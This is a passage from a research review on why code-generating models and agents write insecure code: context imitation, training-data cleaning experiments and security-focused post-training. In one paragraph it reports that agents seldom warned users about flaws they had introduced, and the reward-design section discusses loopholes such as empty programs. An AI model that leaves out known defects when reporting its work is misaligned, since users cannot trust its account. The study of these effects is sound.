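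The judge's errors probably also made any effect look smaller. In another experiment in the same review, the six models scored only 0.61 to 0.66 on a standard accuracy measure (F1, where 1 is perfect) at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. If the judge was right 65% of the time on both kinds of code, a true difference of 10 points would appear as a difference of 3.

The published counts add to the doubt because they don't match the percentages. Wu and colleagues report that, for the average model, about 48 flaws appeared only after vulnerable code and about 31 only after patched code. That is a difference of 17 functions in 200, but their percentages imply a difference of 6 or 7.

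The task may matter even more. The main prompt asked for a function in the same style as the example, but one that solved a different problem in a different domain and didn't copy the logic. If the example lacked a length check on a network packet, the new function might have no packet and no length to check. Wu and colleagues' reading does get some support from another prompt they tried, which asked the model to use exactly the same techniques and to mirror how the example validated its inputs. The outcome was much the same.

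### Coding agents in flawed repositories

The best current evidence comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026), which tested agents that explore a project, edit files and run commands by themselves. The researchers varied only the security of existing code similar to what the agent had to write.

The first of two experiments had 96 tasks. In each, the agent had to build a small web application in a folder next to up to five finished applications. The new application didn't use the others, and the prompt didn't mention them. Each finished application had a secure and an insecure version. The new application counted as a success only if it passed all the functional tests and withstood all the real attacks run against it.

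Compared with an empty project, insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points across GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop was 4.5 points for GLM 5.3 and 2.1 for Claude Opus 5. Secure neighbours raised the rate by 4.4 points on average. With three attempts per task, 3.4 points is about 10 applications out of 288, so the result for any one agent could be chance. All three agents did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones, which is stronger evidence. When the agents were told to follow the style of the existing code, the effect also grew as the number of neighbours rose from one to five.

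The second experiment used 20 places in real C and C++ projects that had once contained a memory flaw. Sun and colleagues deleted the code at each place, described what it should do without mentioning security, and had the agent write a replacement. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw no longer triggered it.

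All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The drop averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was not. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern.

The agents added these flaws themselves. The researchers checked that the original programmers' fix stopped the attack in both versions of every project, so the insecure code elsewhere didn't make a safe solution impossible. A simple lack of skill can't explain the flaws either, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always included the check when it could see one nearby. But the secure version may just give agents the answer, in which case they may fail with insecure examples because they lack information, not because those examples mislead them. The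 C and C++ experiment had no neutral version to settle this. The web experiment did, and agents did worse with insecure code nearby than with no neighbouring code.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked to explain the code instead, they cited similar code with the same weakness in 76.5% of cases. This explanation agrees with the experiment, though an explanation given afterwards need not be the real cause. Few agents volunteered a warning. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 never mentioned the possible flaw in their final message, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of cases.

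Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. In the C and C++ projects, telling agents to follow the existing style widened the difference to 39–55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or asking generally for good security, narrowed it to 11–32 points. With the general request, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt when the nearby code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when it was insecure. In the web tasks, agents that received the warning benefited less from secure nearby code than agents told to follow the existing style did. The warning therefore seems to make agents rely less on existing code, whether good or bad.

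The 35-point figure may not be typical of everyday work. Sun and colleagues chose places where the project contained closely similar code, and they rewrote some of that code by hand so that the examples were mostly secure or mostly insecure. In an ordinary project, the examples would often be mixed. The check also tests only for one known flaw, not whether the new code works.

### Why the results differ

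| Study | Models | Flawed code in the context | What the model had to write | Check | Loss compared with clean context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | Codex base models | Three buggy functions | An unrelated short function | Unit tests | Grew with model size |
| Dinh and colleagues, 2023 | CodeGen and InCoder | The start of the same program | The rest of that program | Unit tests | 23–52 points |
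| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Six post-trained models | One vulnerable function | A function for a different problem | A language model's judgment | 1.0–5.5 points, not significant |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026, web tasks | Three agents | Up to five insecure applications | A separate application | Tests and attacks | 7.8 points on average |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026, C and C++ | Five agents | Similar code in the same project | A missing piece of code | One known attack | 25–49 points |

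The agents of late 2026 are more capable than the models Wu and colleagues tested and still show an effect, so improvements in models do not explain the null result. The loss depends more on how closely the flawed code relates to the task. It is largest when the flaw is in the same program or the agent has to work from similar code, and small when the new code is independent. Wu and colleagues found an average increase of 3.3 points, less than half the 7.8-point difference between secure and insecure neighbours in the web tasks. But the experiment by Wu and colleagues was too small to detect a difference of either size reliably in any one model, so the two studies' numbers conflict less than their conclusions do.

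To test whether relevance matters, Sun and colleagues ran another set of web tasks using neighbours whose weaknesses could not occur in the new application. These insecure neighbours had only small and inconsistent effects, even when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style. In a further test, they made the neighbours insecure in just one respect, such as how they stored passwords. The new applications mostly became weaker in that respect and not in others.

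This favours copying over the idea that a model infers a careless author, because that inference should have made the agents careless in other respects too. The 2021 Copilot also tended to follow the nearest database query. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar pattern, though in multiple-choice questions rather than code. When seven open models answered wrongly after seeing mistakes in the conversation, over 75% of their wrong answers repeated one of those mistakes.

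The Codex result is harder to explain by copying, because an off-by-one error in a function about planets gives a model little to copy into a function about vowels. The buggy examples seem to have lowered the quality of the code in general. Codex was a base model, while the ETH Zurich agents have had extensive post-training, which may have weakened the tendency to match a file's overall quality but not the tendency to reuse nearby patterns. It may also be that both kinds of model have both tendencies and the two experiments detected different ones. Running the web tasks on a base model and on the assistant trained from it would help decide between these explanations.

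Users also often want a model to reuse nearby patterns, since new code should normally fit the project. Post-training may therefore have rewarded this habit, in which case it would not come only from predicting public code in current agents. Either way, how many flaws an agent writes depends partly on the project it works in. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that an editing model repeated an insecure pattern from the user's recent edits in new code in 33% of trials, even though the code around the cursor was safe.

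## Flaws in the training data, and what cleaning it changes

If the flaws in a model's code come from its training data, as the theory of next-token training predicts, then training on cleaner data should make the model write cleaner code. Experiments that put flawed code in the context cannot test this, because they don't change the model's training. A direct test requires finding the flaws in a very large collection of code and then training the same model with and without them.

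### Files that someone later fixed

One way to find flawed files is to check whether anyone has since corrected them. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) did this for The Stack v2, the public dataset behind the StarCoder2 models. Git, the software that stores most version histories, computes a fingerprint from the content of each version of a file. The researchers looked up the fingerprints of the dataset's 583 million files in World of Code, an archive of nearly all public version histories. A file was outdated if a commit in any project had replaced it with a newer version. They counted the change as a bug fix if the commit message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", and as a security fix if the message also contained a CVE number, which identifies a publicly reported vulnerability.

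In a random sample, 17.3% of the files had newer versions, and 17.3% of those had been updated by a bug fix (the matching percentages are a coincidence). That works out to about 3% of all files, or roughly 17 million. The same calculation gives 1.5% for a smaller, filtered version of the dataset. Jahanshahi and Mockus also searched all 87 million files of the filtered version for known vulnerabilities, and found 19,944 that someone had later changed to fix one, or about one file in 4,400. About half of the newer versions had been committed by June 2020, well before the dataset appeared in 2024.

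These counts could be too high. Of 20 commits that the researchers checked by hand, 3 were not clearly bug fixes. The fix commits in the sample of the full dataset also changed about six files each, and presumably not all of those files had a bug. But the counts could also easily be too low. Many programmers fix bugs without using any of the search words, and 58% of the files had never changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that hardly anyone used that code, in which case nobody would have found its bugs. The counts also leave out insecure habits that nobody corrects.

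Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that flawed files make models write flawed code, but acknowledge that nobody had tested this directly. Their 3% figure is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. A file with one bug usually has many sound lines, and a flaw's influence depends on how common it is in similar contexts. A vulnerability in a few files out of 87 million could still influence a model if those files were most of what it had seen on a narrow subject.

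### Why other counts run from 2% to 97%

Other researchers have run static analysers on training data, with very different results. In *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques*, Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues (2022) ran two analysers, Pylint and Bandit, on the Python code in three training sets. Pylint checks mainly for likely errors and poor style, while Bandit checks only for security problems.

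| Training set | Samples | Flagged by Pylint | Flagged by Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE, functions from GitHub | 251,820 | 97% | 5% |
| APPS, solutions to programming problems | 117,232 | 69% | 2% |
| Code Clippy, files from GitHub | 139,655 | 39% | 10% |

Even the ranking of the datasets depends on the analyser, with CodeXGLUE looking worst under Pylint and Code Clippy looking worst under Bandit. The issues Pylint reported most often included undefined variables, bad indentation and overlong lines. Many of the undefined variables are probably a side effect of building datasets from functions cut out of their files, without the definitions they rely on.

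Bandit's figures also need careful interpretation. Three quarters of its findings in Code Clippy were uses of `assert`, a statement that stops a program if a condition is false. Python has an option to skip these statements, so a program should not rely on them for protection, but they are normal in tests. Bandit also could not read more than half of the Code Clippy samples because they were not valid Python, often because they were notebooks or documentation with the wrong file extension. About 22% of the samples it could read had a finding.

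Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, found flaws in 4.98% of Python functions from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2. They used Semgrep, after running a formatting tool over all the code to remove the indentation and line-length problems that had inflated Pylint's counts. A dataset can therefore be 97% flawed by one definition and 5% by another. To test whether models imitate flaws, using the same definition for the training data and the model's output matters more than the total.

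Siddiq and colleagues did compare flaws in the training data with flaws in the output. They examined code from ten versions of a small model, the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, including nine fine-tuned on such data. Some common problems in the training sets, including undefined variables and overlong lines, were also common in the output, and they concluded that bad patterns had leaked from the training sets into the output. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) points out that they ran no statistical or causal analysis of the link. The models were also very weak. Depending on the version, between 16% and 96% of their programs were not valid Python, and a model this weak would probably leave variables undefined whatever data it had learned from.

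### The same model with and without the flagged code

Improta and colleagues tested the effect of removing flawed code from the training data. They took Python functions with written descriptions, kept about 5.5 million that were short enough, and used 80% of them for training. Semgrep, run with 686 rules, flagged 219,723 of these 4.4 million functions. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on all 4.4 million functions, and a second copy on the 4.16 million left after removing the flagged functions and another 37,253 with syntax errors. Each copy then wrote a function for each of the same 551,641 descriptions, none of which were in the fine-tuning data.

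| | Before this fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all the functions | Fine-tuned on the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions flagged by Semgrep | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the share of flagged functions by 63%, from 5.85% to 2.16%, without measurably reducing the model's ability to write working code. The HumanEval scores with and without cleaning, 51% and 50%, differ by only one or two of the 164 problems. But HumanEval consists of short puzzles, so it would probably not show whether the cleaned model had become worse at handling files or network requests, where much of the deleted code would have been useful.

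Unlike most scenario tests, the experiment also provides an estimate of how often human code for the same tasks would be flagged. The test descriptions came from the same pool as the training functions, so Semgrep should have flagged about 5% of the functions that programmers originally wrote for them. The model trained on all the data wrote flagged code slightly more often (5.85%).

Cleaning also made a difference on individual descriptions, according to rough counts calculated from the odds ratio that Improta and colleagues report. For about 24,000 descriptions, only the copy trained on everything wrote a flagged function. For about 3,800, only the copy trained on cleaned data did, and for about 8,100, both did. Cleaning therefore eliminated about three quarters of the first copy's flagged functions, although the second copy wrote some where the first had not.

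One description asked for "an hashed column" based on the listing number of a vehicle. The copy trained on everything used MD5, an outdated hash function that the 2021 Copilot also favoured. The cleaned copy wrote almost the same line with the newer SHA-256. Choosing SHA-256 takes no more skill than choosing MD5, so this looks like a habit that the first copy had learned from its data. (Whether MD5 does any harm here is another matter, since a listing number may not need protection.)

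Cleaning had much less effect on syntax errors. Only 0.84% of the training functions had one, but 7.13% of the first copy's functions did, and removing every broken example from the training data lowered that figure only to 6.68%. Most of these are therefore capability errors, which the model makes without learning them from flawed examples. The large effect on Semgrep's findings and the small effect on syntax errors suggest that the experiment can distinguish imitation from lack of skill.

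### Where the output did not mirror the data

The totals are similar, 4.98% in the data and 5.85% in the output, but the kinds of problem differ greatly. The next table gives the number of Semgrep findings per 100 functions. The figures are approximate because they combine the study's totals with rounded percentages for each category.

| Category | Training functions | Output, trained on everything | Output, trained on the cleaned set | Fall after cleaning |
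|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Maintainability | 1.4 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Security | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Correctness | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 32% |

In three of the four categories, the output of the model trained on everything had slightly fewer findings than its training data. The exception was maintainability problems, which make code harder to read or change. They made up about 20% of the findings in the training data and 65% of those in the output.

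Improta and colleagues trace most of the increase to two kinds of mistake that the model made often and that are rare in human code. In one, it referred to a function without the parentheses that would run it:

```python
return self.is_ready      # refers to the function
return self.is_ready()    # runs it and returns the answer
```

Sometimes the version without parentheses is right, for example if `is_ready` is a stored value rather than a function. Semgrep checked each function without the rest of its program, so it could not always determine which version was correct. In the other case, the model wrote an `if` statement whose two branches did the same thing, so the condition made no difference.

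A model that simply imitated its training data would not make a mistake several times more often than the people who wrote that data. But the data strongly influenced these mistakes, since cleaning it cut maintainability findings by 71%. Low-temperature sampling could explain both facts if the mistake, though rare overall, is the most common continuation in a few contexts. Small models also tend to repeat themselves, and repeating a line in both branches of an `if` produces the second mistake. The findings were indeed more concentrated in the model's code, averaging 2.3 per flagged function compared with 1.4 in the training data.

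Before this fine-tuning, the model's code already had about 5 maintainability findings per 100 functions, so at least some of the problem came from earlier training or from the model's limited skill. Fine-tuning on the full set raised the figure to 8.7, and fine-tuning on the cleaned set lowered it to 2.5.

Cleaning the training data cut security findings by 45%, from about 5,000 to about 2,800, which is less than the 63% fall in flagged functions. The remaining findings may come from habits the model learned in pretraining, on data the researchers could not clean. Some may also come from the tasks themselves. The most common security problem in the training data was CWE-502, the unsafe loading of stored data, and if a task description calls for loading a file in an unsafe format, nearly any function that does so will be flagged.

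### What the fine-tuning experiment leaves open

Improta and colleagues describe their starting model as "pre-trained only", but they used DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, which had already been post-trained to follow instructions. The model was small, and they trained it only once on each version of the data. Random differences between runs are unlikely to explain a 63% fall, but they could affect the results for rarer types of flaw.

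The researchers cleaned only a last, small portion of the model's training data. DeepSeek-Coder's pretraining covered 2 trillion tokens. The 4.4 million functions, at no more than 1,024 tokens each, come to at most 4.5 billion, or less than 0.25% of that. Cleaning this small share changed the output a lot, but it is hard to say what this implies for pretraining. Models may be especially sensitive to whatever they learned last, in which case the result overstates what the same proportion of clean code would do if mixed into pretraining. On the other hand, both copies of the model had already been trained on plenty of flawed code, so cleaning all of the data might have done more.

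Another weakness is that the researchers used the same Semgrep patterns to remove flawed code from the training data and to score the results. Suppose Semgrep recognises a dangerous query when the programmer joins strings with `+` but misses the same query written another way. Cleaning would remove only the first form, and the model could switch to the second. Its score would improve while its code stayed just as unsafe. Improta and colleagues checked 400 findings by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct, so false alarms are not a serious concern, but that check cannot reveal flaws that Semgrep missed. Scoring both sets of output with a second analyser, or attacking the finished programs, would show how much of the improvement is real.

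The experiment also does not separate the effect of removing a bad pattern from the effect of removing code on the same subject. For instance, deleting every function that opens a file without stating its text encoding leaves fewer functions that handle files, and those that remain were written more carefully. The copy trained on the cleaned data probably learned to imitate the careful ones, but its flag rate would also have fallen if it had just opened files less often.

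### Rewriting the flawed functions

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, avoided that last problem by repairing flawed functions instead of deleting them. They ran the analyser SonarQube on about 450,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub code. It found 203,180 "code smells", which are signs of poor design or style but not necessarily bugs. About two thirds were names that broke a convention. The researchers had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rewrite the affected code, which removed 91.6% of the smells. They then fine-tuned three models on the original functions and, separately, on the cleaned ones, and had each write 1,000 functions.

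| Model | Smells before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the original data | After fine-tuning on the cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16 billion | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 126 | 154 | 26 |

Cleaning the data reduced the number of smells by 61% to 83%. Naming smells account for much of this reduction, but other smells still fell by 58% to 80%. The models were five to twelve times the size of the one that Improta and colleagues used, which suggests that the effect is not limited to very small models.

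Here too, the rate of flaws in the output did not match the rate in the data. The training set had about 45 smells per 100 functions, while the models fine-tuned on it produced 15 to 17. All three models had extensive training before this experiment and may have retained some better coding patterns from it. They may also have written shorter functions, which have less room for smells.

The models fine-tuned on cleaned data were also better at filling in a missing line so that a project's tests passed. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, succeeded 88.3% of the time, against 78.7% after training on the original data. Better variable names alone seem unlikely to explain the gain. A capable model wrote the replacement code, so the three models may have improved partly by learning from its style. In 50 projects that had tests, 8.7% of the changes failed them, so the cleaning probably replaced some old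 smells with new bugs. SonarQube also both selected the code to clean and scored the result, as Semgrep did in the other experiment.

None of these smells was specifically a security flaw. The study therefore supports the general point that models reproduce patterns from their training code, but it provides little evidence on whether cleaning the training data makes the models' code harder to attack.

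### A small test aimed at security

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, did focus on security, but their experiment was too small to be strong evidence. They took 113,811 Python functions, a quarter of those in CodeSearchNet, and removed the 6,965 (6%) that Bandit had flagged. They fine-tuned CodeT5, an older and fairly small model, once on the unfiltered set and once on the filtered one, and gave both versions five tasks in which it is easy to introduce a security flaw.

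Most of the answers were unusable. When asked to encrypt a string, both versions wrote the same kind of input check more than 40 times and never encrypted the string. Neither produced a working answer for running a shell command or evaluating an expression, but both wrote safe code for loading data from a file.

That leaves one task, in which the model had to check whether a user exists in a database. The version trained on everything wrote a query open to SQL injection. The other version used the safe method, but it repeated the same condition over and over, and its query would not have run. Xia and Alalfi submitted each prompt three times and got identical answers, so the whole difference in security comes from one pair of broken functions. They call the evidence weak. The difference is in the direction we would expect if models imitate their training data, but another training run could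 easily have reversed it.

In experiments, adding vulnerable examples to the training data raises the share of vulnerable code that models write, which agrees with the cleaning studies.

### Cleaning the pretraining data itself

All of these experiments cleaned the data for fine-tuning. The closest to a test on pretraining is *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), which introduced SwallowCode, a dataset of filtered and rewritten Python. The paper measured the effect of pretraining alone, with no later instruction training or reinforcement learning to affect the result.

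*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, describes how the comparison worked. Each run continued a model's pretraining for 50 billion tokens, with the same architecture, settings and other data, so that only the treatment of the code differed. Removing files that failed to compile led the model to write more correct programs. Having a model rewrite the remaining code for style and content further improved scores on HumanEval and related tests. But one part of the rewriting, automatically renaming functions and variables to fit a style guide, lowered the score on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, by about 10 percentage points. The model may have learned to change names that the tests relied on.

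This is good evidence that the quality of pretraining code affects how well a model programs. However, the study measured correct answers, not security, so it does not show that a model pretrained on safer code writes fewer vulnerabilities. The study also continued the pretraining of an existing model, which had already learned from uncleaned code. The Stack v2 went through many filters, including some for malware and personal data, but He and colleagues note that its developers did not measure how each filter affected the resulting models.

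A decisive experiment would be to pretrain one model on a body of code and another on the same code with the known insecure patterns removed, then attack the programs they write. None of the studies discussed here did this. Cost is an obvious obstacle, and so is the difficulty of finding the flaws. Deleting the 19,944 files with known vulnerabilities would be easy, but it would remove only one file in 4,400 and leave nearly all the common bad practices in place.

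### What the research cannot yet attribute

He et al. sorted the literature's claims into 12 kinds of link between training data and generated code. They found 101 links in 67 papers, and 61 of the links concern whether the code works. Only ten papers connect vulnerable training code with insecure output, and their methods vary widely. Some count vulnerabilities in a dataset, as Jahanshahi and Mockus did, while others count them in code that models generate. Neither count can show that vulnerable training code caused the insecure output. Only one paper covered maintainability, and it measured problems in the output but only suggested public code as the cause.

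Few studies change one property of the training data and hold everything else fixed. Companies rarely disclose what their models trained on, and a new model usually differs from its predecessor in data, design and post-training, so any of these could explain a drop in insecure code. Controlled interventions give mixed results. In one project that the review covers, a combined overhaul of the training data helped every model tested, but neither of its two main corrections, tidying the code and making it match its description, produced a significant overall improvement on its own.

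The review's largest group of links, 24 of the 101, concerns code that is missing from the training data. In one study it cites, models completed 56.1% of Rust tasks correctly when they could have learned about the library features in training, and 32.5% when the features were outside their training data. Cleaning the data cannot prevent mistakes caused by missing code. A wrong call to an unfamiliar library can look much the same whether the model learned it from outdated code or guessed, and outsiders cannot check which happened when the company keeps its training data secret.

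## The same models before and after post-training

The best way to separate imitation from the effects of post-training is to compare an assistant with its base model. Both learned from the same public code in pretraining, so a consistent difference between them must come from post-training.

If a model writes a flaw equally often before and after post-training, post-training isn't needed to explain the flaw, but the model could still be either imitating flawed code or lacking the skill to avoid the flaw. The comparison is imperfect because post-training also uses code, some from public projects and some from other models. People also tend to prompt a base model with an unfinished file and an assistant with a request, and that difference can itself change the result.

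Few studies compare the same model before and after post-training. The companies with the strongest models generally keep the base versions private, and many studies of open models start from a version that has already had instruction tuning, which is training on requests paired with good answers.

A fair comparison also has to measure security and correctness on the same programs, because base models write more code that doesn't work. Suppose 50 out of 100 programs from a base model work, and 25 of those 50 are insecure. After post-training, 90 out of 100 work, and 36 of those 90 are insecure. The number of working but insecure programs has risen from 25 to 36, but their share of working programs has fallen from 50% to 40%, and the number of programs that are both working and secure has risen from 25 to 54.

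### Ordinary instruction tuning

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), which introduced a training method called SafeCoder, has the largest set of matched models. It compares six base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with two tuned versions of each. One version had ordinary instruction tuning, on coding exercises for the code models and on chatbot conversations for the general ones. The other had the same training plus a small set of real security fixes. Each version completed each of 60 written scenarios 100 times, and CodeQL checked the programs that parsed or compiled. The models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date, but the study's design is still the best available.

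| Model | Secure, base | Secure, ordinary tuning | Secure, security tuning | HumanEval, base | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, security tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 14.9% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% | 21.2% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 28.6% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 51.2% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
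| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.4% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 27.2% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

Ordinary tuning reduced the share of insecure programs for all six models, by 6.5 percentage points on average, from about 41% to 35%. Most of the problem was therefore present before post-training, as one would expect if the models had learned it from public code.

A lack of skill could also explain this, and the table gives that explanation some support. The four models whose HumanEval scores rose became 7 to 10 points more secure, while the two whose scores didn't rise gained only about 3 points. Better general programming skill may account for part of the improvement, though six models are too few to be sure. Tuning could also have removed some kinds of flaw and added others, which the totals would not show.

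Other comparisons are narrower. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Both followed insecure instructions in code comments at similar rates, and tuning lowered the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. *Astraios* (2024) compared ways of tuning a model, using the scenarios that Pearce and colleagues wrote for Copilot. Models wrote insecure code less often when tuning updated all their weights, or added small trainable matrices to them, than when it used other methods, so security depends on the tuning method as well as the training examples. The larger tuned models were more likely to write insecure code, which is hard to explain by lack of skill.

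### Training aimed at security

Adding the security fixes raised the share of secure programs to about 91% on average, a much larger effect than ordinary tuning had. The researchers searched 145 million GitHub commits for changes that removed a flaw CodeQL could detect. They kept 465 examples after checking and balancing, and an earlier collection brought the total to 1,268. Training raised the probability of tokens that made the code safe and lowered that of tokens that made it unsafe.

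The improvement barely extended to weaknesses absent from the security examples, where the secure share changed by −4.0 points for StarCoder-1B, +1.1 for CodeLlama, −0.5 for Phi-2 and +9.7 for Mistral. A model that had learned to write code carefully in general should have improved on these weaknesses too, so the models apparently learned mostly replacements for particular insecure patterns.

CodeQL also can't tell whether a program does its job, and the researchers measured correctness only on unrelated tasks. On the *CWEval* (2025) benchmark, which runs both functional and security tests on each program, the SafeCoder version of CodeLlama wrote less code that was both correct and secure than its base model did. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison and found a joint rate of 8.9% for the base model and 7.1% after SafeCoder training. The difference is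 about two of the 119 tasks, so it could be chance. Still, SafeCoder training seemed to remove most flaws when CodeQL checked the code, but it produced no measurable gain in code that was both correct and secure.

For Secure-Instruct, Li and colleagues generated examples of secure code instead of searching for real fixes. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet MITRE's descriptions of 44 weaknesses and had the models write 15,600 examples, keeping only code that passed both CodeQL and SonarQube. They then trained four base models on these examples.

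| Model | Secure by CodeQL, before | Secure by CodeQL, after | Correct and secure in CWEval, before | Correct and secure in CWEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% | 69.8% | 8.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% | 66.4% | 12.5% | 18.3% |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4% | 67.5% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8% | 57.0% | 7.4% | 7.5% |

Li and colleagues report a 157% increase in CodeLlama's joint score, but the trained model still failed to write code that was both correct and secure in 77% of cases. CodeGen2 became 8 points more secure according to CodeQL, but its joint score barely improved. For weak models like these, a lower rate of flaws may not mean more usable code.

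These comparisons also lack a version of each model given the same amount of ordinary tuning. CodeLlama's HumanEval score rose from 25.5% to 35.6% during the same training, so some of its joint gain probably came from writing more code that works. The training examples came from stronger models, so they may also have taught the four models secure techniques they lacked before.

### Rewards for secure code

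In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with a second model, rather than unit tests, to evaluate each attempt. Their method, SecCoderX, uses 24,000 prompts for tasks likely to produce a particular weakness, and the second model checks the code for that weakness.

A reward for security alone would have an obvious loophole, since an empty program has no vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues therefore compare each attempt with the code the model wrote for the same prompt before training. The total reward is

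r = r_format + r_vul + r_len + r_vul × r_len × (1 + r_ast)

Here r_format is 1 for a properly formatted answer, r_vul is 2 if the judge finds the code secure and 0 otherwise, and r_ast measures how closely the code's structure matches that of the earlier code, from 0 to 1. The length term r_len is 1 if the new code is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the earlier code, and it can fall as low as −2 outside wider limits.

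An attempt that fixes the flaw and otherwise changes little, with a similarity of 0.9, scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.8 = 7.8. Leaving the insecure program unchanged scores 2. An empty program scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so the model scores higher by keeping the flaw than by deleting the program.

The next table averages the results over CWEval and another benchmark, CyberSecEval. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so the table compares two stages of post-training. The functionality score gives partial credit, and the joint score counts that credit only for secure code.

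| Model | Secure, before and after | Functionality, before and after | Joint score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 44.0% → 49.0% | 39.4% → 41.8% | 20.0% → 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 47.6% → 55.4% | 52.4% → 51.0% | 28.4% → 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 47.6% → 54.0% | 57.3% → 56.3% | 32.5% → 35.8% |

Joint scores rose by only 2 to 3.5 points. On CWEval alone, where tests rather than another language model checked whether the code worked, CodeLlama's joint score fell slightly. The judge's quality may limit the method. On four sets of labelled code, about 41% of the judge's alarms were false, so training sometimes withheld the reward from safe code.

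*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, by Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), reports larger gains with a method called SRCode. The model is first trained to detect and repair flaws, and then receives rewards for individual tokens. A teacher model marks the parts of each program that make it secure, and each token in those parts gets a bonus. If the program has a vulnerability, all of its tokens share a penalty.

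This raised the joint score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on CWEval from 28.9% to 38.5% in C and C++, and from 45.0% to 54.2% in Python. Nearly all the C and C++ scores in the study fit a set of 52 tasks, each counted once, so the gain there would be five tasks. The first stage alone brought the C and C++ score to 32.7%.

Quan and colleagues also tried plain reinforcement learning without the token bonuses or the practice stage. Security scores on two other benchmarks rose, from 75.9% to 84.5% and from 61.9% to 65.8%, but the joint score in C and C++ fell to 26.9%. They conclude that optimizing for the overall reward made the model worse at difficult security tasks. However, the fall amounts to only about one task out of 52, and the Python score rose slightly, so this is weak evidence that the reward caused a defect.

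### What a later fix shows about the cause

Removing a flaw through post-training doesn't show where it came from, because training on secure examples could fix either a flaw the model imitated from its training data or one caused by its limited ability. The experiment that fine-tuned the same model with and without flawed functions is better evidence of where flaws come from, because it changed the supposed cause and kept the rest of the training almost the same.

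Later training can, however, help to rule out lack of skill as the cause of insecure code. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) left the weights of base models unchanged and trained only small additions to them. The most successful method placed a short sequence of learned numbers in front of the prompt, which raised CodeGen2-16B's share of secure code from 67.3% to 80.9%.

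The base model must already have had much of the ability needed to write the additional secure programs, since a better prefix was enough to bring it out. It was a base model, so no reward could have taught it to write insecure code by default. Imitation is therefore the more likely explanation for the flaws that disappeared, though the prefix was trained on about 140,000 secure examples and may have added some new information. Lee and colleagues found that the prefix worked best on flaws with a recognisable form, such as SQL injection. Path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, was harder to remove because preventing it depends on what the program should allow.

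They also found that sampling at a higher temperature made the code more secure, raising CodeGen2-16B to 87.7%. They attribute this to low temperatures amplifying insecure patterns from the training data, which next-token theory predicts when the insecure version is the most common. But higher temperatures also produce stranger code, and an analyser may detect fewer of the flaws in it.

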